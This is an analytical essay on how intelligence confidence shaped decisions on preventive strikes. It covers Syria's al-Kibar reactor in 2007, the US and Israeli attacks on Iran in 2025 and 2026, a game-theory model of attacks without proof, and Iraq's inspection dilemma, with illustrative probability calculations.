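In June 2007, five months before US intelligence agencies reversed their judgment on Iran, President Bush had to decide whether to bomb a nuclear reactor in Syria. The agencies were sure that it was a reactor but had found no other part of a weapons programme. Bush decided not to attack. Israel, which had supplied the most important evidence, destroyed the building on September 6.

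### The reactor at al-Kibar

That April, Meir Dagan, head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had brought CIA Director Michael Hayden colour photographs of al-Kibar, a site near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. American agencies had already noticed the building in satellite pictures but could not tell what it was for. Hayden recalled in the Ynetnews interview *Ex-CIA director* that it looked like a Walmart from the air.

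The new photographs were taken from the ground, some of them before the Syrians disguised the building with thin outer walls and a false roof. According to the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), they showed a reactor vessel under construction, with tubes arranged like those at Yongbyon, where North Korea makes plutonium. No power lines led away from the building, and the reactor was poorly suited to research. Analysts matched the building's windows, doors and ducts in the photographs to those in the satellite pictures.

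The CIA checked this evidence much more carefully than it had the evidence on Iraq. Hayden's experts looked for signs of forgery and doubted only one picture, in which someone might have altered the writing on a truck. Hayden gave the evidence to a "red team" of analysts who were new to the case and told them to argue that the building was not a reactor. They concluded that if it wasn't a reactor, it had to be a fake reactor.

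In June, Hayden told Bush he had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear work for ten years. He had medium confidence that North Korea had built the reactor, and low confidence that it was part of a nuclear weapons programme. The CIA had found no plant to separate plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, no means of making the fuel and no team designing a bomb. The journalist Bob Woodward later reported Hayden's four judgments, which appear in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush’s Decision on Al Kibar* (2011).

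In a memoir passage quoted in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017), Hayden recalls telling Bush that the reactor was part of a weapons programme: "Of course it is." He was almost certain, but he was relying on inference.

The failure to find a separation plant should have changed the probability of a weapons programme very little. If analysts would otherwise have put that probability at 95 percent, and would have missed a real plant 70 percent of the time, then failing to find one lowers it only to 93 percent. Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control expert who founded Arms Control Wonk, could not understand why anybody found the failure reassuring.

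### Why Bush held back

According to Hayden, Bush said that his preemption policy required an imminent threat, and that low confidence in a weapons programme made an attack very hard to justify. This was a stricter test than his administration's 2002 policy, which allowed action despite uncertainty about when an enemy would attack. It also combined the strength of the evidence with the imminence of the threat, although even a perfectly documented weapons programme would not have been an imminent threat if Syria was years from a bomb.

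Iraq explains much of the caution. After Hayden's briefing, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said she wished she had had such intelligence officers a few years earlier. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) argues that Bush could not get his intelligence agencies to support another major military operation based mainly on their work. Only Vice President Cheney argued for bombing. Woodward reports that Hayden told others he had shaped the briefing to discourage an attack. Hayden stuck to the facts, but he chose which question would get the "low" confidence rating.

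Friedman and Zeckhauser also argue that the United States lost little by continuing to study the reactor, because it was years from producing weapons-grade material. That is true of the danger from a Syrian bomb, but a strike had an earlier deadline. Bombing the reactor after it started could have spread radioactive material, so, as Lewis pointed out, the time to strike was before then. American officials later said that it could have started at any time, although weeks or months of testing were likely first.

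To meet this deadline, most of Bush's advisers favoured publishing the photographs, giving Syria days or weeks to dismantle the reactor under inspection, and bombing it if Syria refused. They needed Israel's permission to publish, which Dagan would not give. But Hayden was "pretty comfortable" that Israel would strike if the United States did not, and the likelihood of an Israeli strike made it much easier for the United States to hold back.

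### One body of evidence, two decisions

The two governments agreed about the reactor but disagreed about how Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would respond if it were bombed. Hayden's analysts thought Assad would start a war, because he had already been humiliated by having to withdraw from Lebanon in 2005. Dagan expected him to do nothing if Israel attacked secretly and kept quiet afterwards, since a war would expose the reactor he had been hiding. Assad did not retaliate, and Hayden has conceded that Dagan was right.

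This disagreement alone could have produced opposite decisions. Suppose a real threat would do 1,000 units of harm, and an air strike had a 0.9 chance of working, since the target was a single exposed building. If Syria does not respond and the strike does 10 units of harm, the threshold probability is about 1 percent. If the strike sets off a war that does 500 units of harm, the threshold is 56 percent. Suppose also that both governments put the chance of a real threat at 30 percent, which is lower than the chance of a weapons programme because Syria would also have to finish the bomb, threaten someone with it and ignore deterrence. A government that believed Dagan would attack, and one that believed Hayden's analysts would hold back.

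Israel also had more to lose from a Syrian bomb than the United States did, and it treated the reactor as sufficient grounds for an attack. Dagan held that Israel could not accept an enemy state having nuclear weapons. The United States wanted evidence of the rest of the programme before it would attack without warning.

Four years later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The pumps and pipes at the site could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor, and inspectors had found particles of processed uranium there. Syria claimed that the building was related to missiles and that the uranium came from Israeli munitions, which the agency thought improbable. The agency noted in a footnote that absolute proof is impossible in such cases and that inspectors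 have to draw "reasonable" inferences.

The agency thus supported Hayden's high-confidence judgment. It could not settle his low-confidence one, because Syria had refused access to three other sites that might have been connected to the reactor. It also regretted that nobody had given it the information in time, and that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts.

Later events made the Israeli decision look better. Syria fell into civil war in 2011, and by 2015 the Islamic State controlled the site, according to NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*. But nobody could have counted on these events in 2007, and a running reactor might have changed the course of the war.

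### Iran in June 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, missile bases, military commanders and nuclear scientists. American bombers struck three nuclear sites later that month. This time the US agencies' published view was that Iran was not building a weapon.

In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, US intelligence agencies judged that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the nuclear weapons programme he suspended in 2003, though "pressure has probably built on him to do so" (quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Behind the Strike*). They also reported that Iranians had begun to discuss nuclear weapons openly, and that this had emboldened those who wanted them.

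Iran's capability was less reassuring. Just Security's *Why War?* collects the figures. By May 2025 Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, up from 275 kilograms in February. This would have been enough for nine bombs if enriched further to 90 percent, the level normally used in weapons. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) estimated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in "probably less than one week". British, French and German ministers thought the nuclear programme went well beyond any credible civilian purpose.

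Few people disputed those figures, but there was disagreement over whether Iran was secretly working on the weapon itself. Israel claimed that Iranian scientists were developing all the necessary components, including a uranium metal core and a neutron initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu warned that Iran could have a weapon within a year, or even within a few months.

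Israel's claim and the American assessment could both have been true, because scientists can develop components before their leader has ordered a bomb. But outsiders could not check what Israel had found. Israeli officials shared their conclusions with President Trump on February 4, and the US agencies still reported in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Presumably the agencies either doubted the Israeli evidence or thought it showed only preparation.

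When a reporter reminded Trump that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had presented this judgment to Congress, he replied, "I don't care what she said," and added that he thought Iran had been "very close to having" a bomb. He and the agencies largely agreed if he meant that Iran could build one quickly, but he was contradicting them without giving any evidence if he meant that it was already doing so.

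On June 20, after Trump had publicly called her wrong, Gabbard wrote that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish the assembly. Her emphasis had changed, but the statement was consistent with the March judgment because it depended on Iran making that decision. Many people still took it as a reversal.

According to an article in The Cipher Brief, either Western agencies had suffered one of their worst failures in years, or politicians had seriously distorted intelligence to justify a war they already wanted. The leaders may instead have accepted most of the facts but given little weight to the absence of a decision in Tehran. Just Security explains the difference between Israeli and American judgments in much this way, although it somewhat understates the dispute over secret weapons work.

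### The one-yard line

At a closed Senate hearing on June 17, CIA Director John Ratcliffe defended giving little weight to that absence. He compared Iran to an American football team that had advanced 99 yards and stood one yard from scoring, and argued that it would be absurd to say such a team didn't intend to score.

The comparison is weak evidence of Iran's intent. A football team moves 99 yards only to score, but Iran could have wanted a large stock of enriched uranium to build bombs, to bargain for an end to sanctions, or to keep the option of building a bomb later. It expanded enrichment after Trump withdrew in 2018 from the agreement that limited it, and it had been enriching to 60 percent since 2021. Since Iran spent four years close to being able to build a bomb, it probably had some aim other than building one immediately.

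Suppose there was a 20 percent chance, before considering the stockpile, that Iran had decided to build a bomb. Suppose also that Iran had a 90 percent chance of accumulating this much uranium if it had decided to build one, and a 60 percent chance if it was only bargaining or keeping its options open. The stockpile then raises the chance that Iran had decided to build a bomb from 20 to 27 percent, which makes it some evidence, but much weaker evidence than the football comparison suggests.

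Ratcliffe's comparison works much better as a point about warning time. An attacker that waits for proof of a decision may not get it until too late. This is a serious problem even if the decision is unlikely, and it can be added to the earlier calculation. As before, the harm is 1,000, and force costs 50 and has an even chance of working. Let the chance that Iran will decide to build a bomb and threaten others with it be 20 percent, and let *d* be the chance of detecting the decision in time to strike just as effectively. Attacking now has an expected cost of 150. Waiting, and attacking only if the decision becomes visible, costs

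0.2 × [550*d* + 1,000(1 − *d*)]

which is less than 150 if *d* is above 56 percent. If the chance of the decision is 40 percent instead, *d* must be above 83 percent.

The argument therefore depends on how likely the agencies were to see the decision in time, which neither Ratcliffe nor his critics publicly estimated. The DIA's "less than one week" was the time needed to enrich the uranium. Iran would then have had to make a working weapon. Published estimates for that step commonly ranged from several months to a year or two, so the agencies might have had more warning than the football comparison implies. But Israel said that Iran had already made progress on the components, and American agencies had once taken more than three years to notice that Iran had stopped its weapons work.

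Israel had another reason to hurry, which had little to do with whether Khamenei had made a decision. It estimated that Iran planned to increase its arsenal from about 2,500 ballistic missiles to 8,000 within two years. Meanwhile, Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah and Iran's other allies. A war in 2027 would have been much more damaging to Israel than one in 2025. This is the "better now than later" reasoning that Levy describes, and a leader could accept it while agreeing with the entire American assessment. But it makes the case for war depend much less on Iran being close to a bomb, which Netanyahu emphasised in public.

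### The reasons for war in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, during negotiations, and killed Khamenei in the opening strikes. Trump had said the previous year's bombing "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. In his State of the Union address four days before the 2026 attack, he said Iran was starting to rebuild its nuclear programme and was working on missiles that would "soon" reach the United States.

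Trump's missile claim is the easiest to check. Landay, Pamuk and Slattery (2026) reported in *Trump Iranian missile claim unsupported by U.S. intelligence, say sources* that two sources knew of no change to the DIA's 2025 assessment that Iran could have an intercontinental missile by 2035. Another source thought Iran would probably need up to eight years to develop one, even with Chinese or North Korean help. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more careful than Trump, saying only that Iran was on a path to "one day" being able to develop such weapons.

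Even the 2035 date depended on a decision by Iran. The DIA wrote that Iran could adapt its satellite launchers into a usable missile by then "should Tehran decide to pursue the capability", as quoted by The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper also reported that the agency's one-page graphic forecast 60 Iranian long-range missiles by 2035. A reader who saw only that number could easily have missed the condition. The agency had no obvious reason to play down the danger, since DIA (2025) announced the assessment as a guide to the threats that a planned American missile shield would face. Gabbard repeated the date and the condition after the war began, according to the Washington Examiner's *Missile threat to grow exponentially over the next decade*.

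Officials gave several other reasons as well:

| Stated reason | Reported assessment or response |
|---|---|
| Iranian missiles would soon reach the United States | Possible by 2035, if Iran decided to build them |
| Iran was on the brink of a nuclear capability | Intelligence officials questioned this |
| Iran was going to attack first | Senator Mark Warner, whom Rubio had briefed, said there was no evidence of a planned first strike on the United States |
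| Israel was about to attack, and Iran would retaliate against American bases | Iran did have missiles that could reach the bases |
| An attack could bring down the regime | The CIA thought that hardliners might replace Khamenei |

The danger to American bases was real. A CNN report carried by KQ2 noted that Iran's short-range missiles could hit them, though its sources knew of no Iranian effort to build a missile to strike the United States itself. But by Rubio's account, the danger would arise because Israel was going to attack. The United States could have tried to stop Israel, and leaving that option out of an estimate of Iran's intentions means treating Israel's choice as a fact about Iran. Trump rejected Rubio's account, saying that in his opinion Iran was going to attack first and that he might have forced Israel's hand.

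Officials gave so many reasons for the war that disproving one did not undermine the decision, because they could rely on another. On April 2, Trump said he did not care about Iran's highly enriched uranium because it was underground, although the nuclear danger had been one of his main reasons for the war.

### Did Trump override sound warnings?

The 2025 dispute was mostly about whether there was a threat, while the best-documented warnings in 2026 were about what force would achieve and what harm it would cause. In early February Netanyahu told Trump that a war would quickly shatter Iran's military, leave the regime too weak to keep retaliating, and perhaps bring it down. Ratcliffe reportedly called the idea of regime change "farcical", and Rubio dismissed it with a swear word. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the risks without recommending for or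 against an attack.

Brian O'Neill draws on these reports in Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission*. He argues that the agencies gave relevant warnings, including about the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump went ahead anyway, so the war was not an intelligence failure. In what O'Neill calls "permission capture", analysts may do good work and get it to the president, but it has little effect because the president prefers people who make action sound easy. Those people may be foreign leaders, loyalists or advisers who have learned not to object.

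O'Neill rejects the more forgiving explanation that Trump faced conflicting advice and made a reasonable judgment that turned out badly. His reason is that the senior officials who dismissed regime change did not hedge. He finds the same pattern later, when leaked assessments contradicted claims of decisive success, and again when Trump set aside doubts about Iran's intentions to reach a temporary agreement. Fighting resumed on July 8.

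However, officials could think regime change was a fantasy and still favour bombing Iran's missiles and navy, which were also among Trump's stated aims. The reports show that his advisers rejected one of the main benefits Netanyahu had promised, but not that most of them opposed the war. "Permission capture" is also an easy charge to make against any president who rejects advice and then does badly. The charge is most convincing when a president demands much stronger evidence from those who urge caution than from those who urge action, and O'Neill's repeated examples suggest that Trump did.

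Some of the military preparations support him too. In *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Dan Lomas and Matthew Savill argue that a government expecting wide Iranian retaliation would have sent more air defences to the Gulf states beforehand. They add that a government expecting trouble in the Strait of Hormuz might have attacked the Revolutionary Guards' small boats before Iran's larger warships. They prefer a simpler explanation to O'Neill's and suggest that Trump followed his instincts, encouraged by the easy capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

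Michael Rubin, a former Pentagon official, thinks the agencies did not deserve so much trust. In *The Intelligence Community Fails on Iran*, written for the Middle East Forum ten days into the war, he accuses the National Intelligence Council of groupthink and of playing politics. He claims that it reversed its view of Iran in 2007 by changing a definition, to stop Bush from acting. He also says that the CIA and the DIA failed to foresee that Iran and its allies would attack countries from Cyprus to Oman.

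Rubin's account of 2007 is mostly wrong. The footnote's narrow definition did mislead readers, but the agencies also had new intelligence, and the IAEA later supported their main finding. His complaint about Iran's retaliation is harder to judge. Trump also called the attacks on the Gulf states a surprise, but within days intelligence officials disputed this in leaks.

The agencies' record on secret weapons programmes is poor enough to justify scepticism, but a leader who distrusts an estimate should become less certain, not adopt the opposite view. If the agencies put the chance of a threat at 10 percent and their work is worthless, the leader should go back to the base rate and any other evidence, which may also point to a low figure, rather than assume the chance is 90 percent. The agencies also seem to have been right on the question that most angered Rubin. He attacked the council for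 a leaked judgment that the war would not change the regime, and the regime had not fallen more than five months after the war began.

O'Neill wants Congress to receive a record of what the agencies believed before any use of force, including their dissents, confidence levels and gaps in evidence. The record would not restrain a determined president, but it would let Congress compare later claims with the original estimate without relying on leaks, which supply most of what the public knows about these decisions.

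### Do the words make a difference?

Leaders can interpret "low confidence", "very close" and "soon" in many ways. Intelligence agencies have often avoided numbers because they fear that a figure such as 65 percent will make a guess look scientific and encourage a leader to act on it. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear in experiments with 407 officials at two advanced military education programmes and 3,017 members of the public recruited online.

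Participants in the first experiment read about proposed military actions, including a hostage rescue and a drone strike. Half saw the chances in words and half as percentages. In one version of the rescue, the hostages were "likely", or 65 percent likely, to be in a certain compound. If they were there, special forces were "very likely", or 80 percent likely, to get them out alive. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

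Numbers made people more cautious, the opposite of what the agencies feared. Average support for acting fell by 0.45 points among the online participants, but by only 0.10 points among 208 officials at the National War College, which could easily have been chance. The only clear effect among those officials was a 0.92-point fall for the version of the rescue just described. That might also have been chance, since there were nine scenarios to compare, but 199 officials in the other programme read only that version and reacted in much the same way. With numbers instead of words, their support for acting fell from 5.33 to 4.52 and their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

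There is good evidence that numbers make officials more cautious in one scenario, but little evidence that they do so generally. The researchers do not know whether the caution came from careful thought or from a dislike of deciding by numbers. Officials may be more cautious because they can multiply percentages. If there is a 65 percent chance that the hostages are there, and an 80 percent chance of rescuing them if they are, the chance of success is 52 percent. Officials who are told only "likely" and "very likely" cannot do this calculation, so they may not notice how far the combined chance falls. A case for preventive force usually has more steps than a hostage rescue.

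In the second experiment, participants estimated the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true, using either percentages or seven set phrases. The officials who used percentages had error scores 14 percent worse than those who used phrases, because they chose extreme figures more often. The least accurate participants accounted for most of this difference, which was too small to distinguish from chance among those with better than average scores. Numbers may therefore make leaders more careful but weak analysts more overconfident. Training can probably reduce the overconfidence, since the Canadian analysts Mandel and Barnes studied gave numerical forecasts and were, if anything, too cautious.

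Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested how officials use information about confidence. They gave 223 officials at the National War College a probability for each scenario and told them how reliable the evidence was, how much analysts disagreed, and whether further study could change the estimate. Officials were most willing to act immediately when the analysts agreed and expected to learn little more. Their average support for delay in that case was 4.31 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.01 when the analysts disagreed and 5.19 when the analysts agreed but thought new information could change their view.

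These were quick answers to imaginary cases, and none involved a preventive war. But they suggest that officials can use much more information than a single word such as "low". Hayden could have told Bush that there was, say, a 95 percent chance the reactor was part of a weapons programme, that this was an inference from its design, and that a few more months of searching might or might not reveal the missing plant. Bush might still have refused to bomb the reactor, but he would have had to explain why 95 percent was not enough.

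## How concealment and bluff lead to attacks without proof

President Bush invaded Iraq in 2003 without proof of a weapons programme, but in 2007 he refused to bomb Syria's reactor without such proof. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro, argues that a government can reason correctly and still attack a country that is not arming. This can happen because a country can arm in secret, and both governments know it. The usual explanation for Bush's two decisions is instead that his administration misread the evidence on Iraq and learned from the mistake.

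### The model

The model has two players. D, the deterrer, is the stronger state and wants to keep its advantage. T, the target, could improve its position by building a weapon. In the case of Iraq, D is the United States. The game has four steps:

1. T decides whether to arm. Arming is expensive, and the weapon takes time to build.
2. D gets a signal about T's decision. The signal is imperfect, so D may see nothing even though T is arming.
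3. D either strikes or leaves T alone.
4. If T has armed and D has not stopped it, T can demand concessions that D would previously have refused.

Because the weapon takes time to build, D has a chance to strike before T finishes it. In earlier models, shifts in power just happen, as they do with economic growth. In this model, T chooses whether to cause the shift, so D can try to deter it.

A simplified version leaves out the bargaining over concessions and any damage that a strike does to T beyond the loss of the weapon. As in the expected-cost rule, H is the harm to D, C is the cost of a strike and e is the chance that the strike works. Here H is also what T would gain from the weapon. T spends k on arming, and d is the chance that D detects it.

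Suppose first that D sees everything. It will strike any T that arms, provided that

eH > C

T knows this, so if strikes are reliable, it doesn't arm, because arming would waste k. D can see that T hasn't armed, and there is no war. If eH is less than C, a strike costs more than it saves, so D accepts the weapon and again there is no war. Debs and Monteiro find that under perfect information peace always prevails, however large the shift in power would be.

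Now suppose that D misses some secret programmes. If it strikes only when it has evidence, T gets its weapon with probability 1 − de, so arming is worthwhile when

(1 − de)H > k

If both conditions hold, T is tempted to arm secretly and D is tempted to strike without evidence.

In this example, H is 100, C and k are each 20, strikes always work, and D detects half of all secret programmes. If D never struck without evidence, T would arm, because it would give up 20 for an even chance of gaining 100. But D would then have to assume that T was arming even when it saw no evidence, so D would strike. If D always struck, T would have no reason to arm, and D would lose 20 each time without destroying anything.

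In the only stable outcome, each side is unpredictable. T arms one time in three. D strikes whenever it has evidence, and 60 percent of the time when it has none. If T arms, it has a 20 percent chance of escaping both detection and a strike made without evidence. That chance is worth 20 to T, the same as the cost of arming. When D sees nothing, there is still a 20 percent chance that T is arming, so holding back gives D an expected loss of 20, the same as striking. Governments don't choose at random, but these odds can represent how uncertain each is about what the other will do.

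In 300 such cases, the results would be:

| What T is doing | Cases | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Arming, and D detects it | 50 | 50 |
| Arming, and D sees nothing | 50 | 30 |
| Not arming | 200 | 120 |

D makes 150 attacks without evidence, and 120 of them hit states that are not arming. D reasons correctly but cannot tell the 50 states with hidden programmes from the 200 with none.

This gets worse when D loses less by striking. If a strike reduces D's payoff by 10 instead of 20, D is willing to attack when it sees a 10 percent chance that T is arming. T responds by arming less often, in about 55 cases out of 300. But D still has to strike as often as before when it sees no evidence, since otherwise T would go back to arming. Attacks on states that are not arming therefore rise from 120 to 147, and nine out of ten attacks without evidence are now mistaken.

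The political scientist David Lake, whose work Debs and Monteiro criticise, summarises their findings in a reply on the blog The Duck of Minerva. They find that preventive war becomes more likely, and more likely to be mistaken, when D loses little by fighting, when war is effective and when D knows little about T's programme. Greater effectiveness lowers the threshold C/(eH), so D attacks on weaker suspicions. In the simplified version, 78 percent of attacks without evidence are mistaken if strikes work nine times in ten, and 80 percent if they always work. However, the number of mistaken attacks falls from 148 to 120 over that range, because more reliable strikes deter T better, so D can make fewer of them.

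### Iraq and North Korea

Debs and Monteiro think the United States expected to defeat Iraq easily because it had done so in 1991, but a nuclear Iraq would have been almost immune to invasion. The September 11 attacks made American leaders less confident that their intelligence agencies would spot a threat in time and more worried that Iraq might give a bomb to terrorists. In the model's terms, d seemed lower and H seemed higher, which would explain why the war came in 2003 and not earlier.

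The model also helps explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which really was building a bomb. North Korea could have inflicted terrible damage on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons, so C was very high. Debs and Monteiro add that a North Korean bomb would have changed little, because the United States had few military options against North Korea anyway. This second reason is less convincing, because a bomb could also threaten countries that North Korea's existing weapons could not reach.

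They also call the invasion of Iraq the "paradigmatic application" of the one percent doctrine, but that doctrine doesn't fit the model well. It treats a small chance as a certainty, while D in the model doesn't attack when the probability is below its threshold.

### Does misperception explain Iraq better?

In a 2010/11 article, Lake argued that theories of rational bargaining deserve only "two cheers" for explaining the Iraq war. States can always hide information and break promises, so these problems cannot explain why the United States invaded Iraq and not some other country. Lake put more weight on bias and self-delusion, arguing that the Americans ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes and that Saddam Hussein failed to grasp how determined they were.

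Debs and Monteiro reply that the problems are always present but vary in severity, as the comparison with North Korea shows. They think Saddam's strategy was risky but not irrational. He hoped that Russia or France would prevent an invasion and that, if they failed, American casualties would turn the public against the war.

Lake welcomed the new model but still had three objections. First, it relies on uncertainty, whereas everyone in the Bush administration was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing forbidden weapons. Second, the administration made no serious estimate of what governing Iraq after the war would cost. Third, the model doesn't explain why Saddam, facing almost certain invasion, did so little to show that he had no forbidden weapons.

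The first objection is partly right, because the intelligence agencies were less certain than Lake suggests. They had only moderate confidence in their main nuclear judgment, and the State Department's analysts dissented. But the leaders who made the decision did not behave as D would. The access that inspectors regained in November 2002 should have raised d. In the numerical example, once D can detect 80 percent of secret programmes, T no longer gains by arming and D has no reason to attack without proof. A government reasoning like D would have wanted the inspections to continue.

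Debs and Monteiro can answer that inspections are temporary. Iraq let the inspectors in only under threat of invasion, and the United States could not keep an invasion force waiting indefinitely. If the inspectors left again, as they had in 1998, d would fall to its earlier level. This is a good reason to doubt that inspections would solve the problem permanently, but it hardly explains why the United States hurried to invade in March 2003, when the inspectors were finding no sign of a nuclear programme.

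Lake's point about cost is even stronger. The model shows what D should do given its estimate of C, and a government that leaves the cost of an occupation out of that estimate will attack when it shouldn't. Debs and Monteiro acknowledge that their approach cannot explain where preferences come from, such as the administration's great fear of an Iraqi bomb. It also cannot explain a badly wrong estimate of C. The model therefore shows how the United States could have attacked an unarmed Iraq without making any of the several errors found in the historical record.

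### Did Saddam bluff?

In the model, a T that is not arming has no way to prove it. Iraq could at least try to, by opening its files and buildings to inspectors. Lake follows a common explanation for why it did so badly, which is that Saddam was addressing several audiences at once and wanted Iran and Iraq's own Shia majority to think he might still have weapons of mass destruction. The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that he valued this ambiguity. On this view, the bluff led to the invasion because the United States believed it.

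Debs and Monteiro accept that this may have played a part but point out that Saddam had been addressing the same audiences for more than a decade before the invasion, so his bluff cannot explain why the war came when it did. The bluff is also hard to reconcile with Iraq's repeated public denials of having such weapons. Those denials are not decisive, though, because a leader who wants Iran to be unsure may deny having weapons while obstructing the people who could confirm the denial.

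American forces captured many of the regime's records in 2003, including recordings of Saddam's meetings with his advisers. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that uses these records, finds no new evidence that he stayed ambiguous to deter Iran or a domestic uprising, but a great deal of evidence that Iraqi officials feared punishment if they admitted what they had done.

### The cheater's dilemma

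In *Cheater's Dilemma*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes the problem Iraq had created for itself. The United Nations would not lift sanctions while Iraq kept denying its past programmes. But each new admission showed that Iraq had lied before, which also made the UN unlikely to lift them.

In 1991, Saddam ordered his officials to destroy the banned weapons and cover up the work that had produced them. Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons industries, persuaded him to declare only what the inspectors already knew. That spring Kamil told the scientist preparing Iraq's nuclear declaration, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already." The regime expected the inspections to be short and simple, but by hiding the evidence of its old programmes, it also hid much of the evidence that it had ended them.

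By August 1991 Saddam was complaining in a recorded meeting that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and had received "not even a piece of bread" in exchange. His foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, feared that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack. Iraq made its largest admissions only after Kamil defected in 1995, when it had to assume he had told everything.

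Outsiders have good reason to be suspicious of late, partial admissions. Suppose inspectors think there is an even chance that a country is still hiding weapons. They judge that it would make such an admission 60 percent of the time if it were, to protect the rest, and 40 percent of the time if it had nothing left. The admission should then raise their estimate that it is still hiding weapons from 50 to 60 percent, so a country with nothing left to hide can look guiltier by telling the truth.

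The dilemma was worst just before the war. Braut-Hegghammer explains in an abstract for an Oxford talk that new admissions of past deception in 2002 and 2003 would have strengthened the case for an invasion. The regime also had much more trouble getting its own people to cooperate with the inspectors than outsiders realised. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which summarises this part of the argument, officials feared that a new disclosure would anger their unpredictable leader even if he had authorised it. An order to cooperate could therefore produce evasive answers and missing documents, which American analysts mistakenly believed were directed from the top.

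*Sanctions with Inspectors* agrees with most of this but argues that it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. A threat gives leaders a reason to comply only if they believe that compliance will end the punishment. By the late 1990s the Clinton administration had made clear that it wanted Saddam gone and that sanctions would last as long as he stayed in power. Saddam then had little to gain from satisfying the inspectors, and doing so was a risk. They wanted lists of former weapons sites, which would also have served as target lists for air strikes, and access to buildings used by his personal security services.

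The chapter's criticism is fair, but its explanation and Braut-Hegghammer's complement each other. Fear of Saddam explains why officials were evasive even when Baghdad wanted to cooperate, and distrust of the United States explains why Baghdad often did not want to. The bluffing explanation is weaker because the newer evidence gives it little support. It may still describe part of Saddam's thinking, since a leader who cannot get sanctions lifted has little reason to give up the benefits of being feared.

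A regime that has cheated, fears its punishers and terrifies its own officials will probably obstruct inspectors whether or not it still has weapons, so its obstruction is much weaker evidence than it looks. Robert Jervis thought that Iraq's obstruction was easier to explain if it was hiding weapons, which was a natural conclusion in 2002. A believable promise of relief would have made the obstruction more informative, because a disarmed Iraq would then have had more reason to open up.

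### Osirak: an attack that hid the programme

Israel had tried to stop Iraq's nuclear work long before the inspections began. On June 7, 1981, it bombed the Osirak reactor complex near Baghdad, which Iraq had bought from France. The reactors were under IAEA safeguards, so inspectors checked the nuclear material there, but they did not see Iraq's later weapons work.

Saddam had told his scientists to explore a weapons option after he came to power in 1979. *Sanctions with Inspectors* recounts that the attack persuaded him to devote more resources to the programme. The scientists began drawing up concrete plans for a weapon, and Saddam told them to avoid sensitive foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. This ruled out making plutonium or building centrifuges on a large scale. Iraq chose other ways of enriching uranium, mainly with electromagnets, and first separated uranium isotopes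 this way in January 1986. By 1987 it had a group dedicated to building a bomb.

Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 study of the strike concluded that its effects were mixed. It turned an exploratory effort into a determined secret weapons programme, but it also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Defenders of the strike emphasise the delay and the fact that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991, while critics emphasise the larger programme that followed.

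The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor. He already wanted a nuclear option in 1979, so Israel did not create his ambition. But the claim that the strike stopped Iraq from getting the bomb is hard to defend. Braut-Hegghammer and another historian of the programme, Gudrun Harrer, both conclude that Iraq would probably have acquired nuclear weapons in the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, so the war he provoked did much more to stop him than the bombing of Osirak.

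The bombing also made Iraq harder to watch. Israeli intelligence began to hear about the secret enrichment programme only in 1989, and the United States discovered its extent only after the Gulf War. Mohamed ElBaradei later compared the IAEA of those years to "a beat cop with a blindfold". Because Iraq hid the programme well, Israel had good reason for most of the 1980s to think that the strike had succeeded. The shock of discovering the programme also contributed to the false alarm of 2002.

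### Losing sight of Iran's uranium

On June 13, 2025, the day Israel began bombing, Iran had more than 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. The joint statement *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), published by the UK government, put this at more than ten "significant quantities", the IAEA's term for roughly the amount needed for one bomb. Inspectors had been able to measure the stockpile until then. The Israeli and American strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but also ended the inspectors' access to the uranium.

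In November 2025, the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had since returned to many of the undamaged sites. The war that began in February 2026 stopped all their work in the country. In June 2026, the IAEA (2026) told the board that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the nuclear material at the bombed sites, meaning it no longer had an unbroken record of how much there was and where. To restore the record, inspectors would have to find and measure the material again, and some of it may be under rubble.

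An interim deal between the United States and Iran briefly offered a way to resume inspections of the enrichment sites, which ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) describes as a key part of the deal. Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told a Russian state outlet in early July that the agency believed the uranium was still at Iran's nuclear facilities. He may well be right, but no inspector has been able to check. Fighting resumed that month. In September the United States, Britain, France and Germany noted in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the agency could not verify that nobody had diverted the material.

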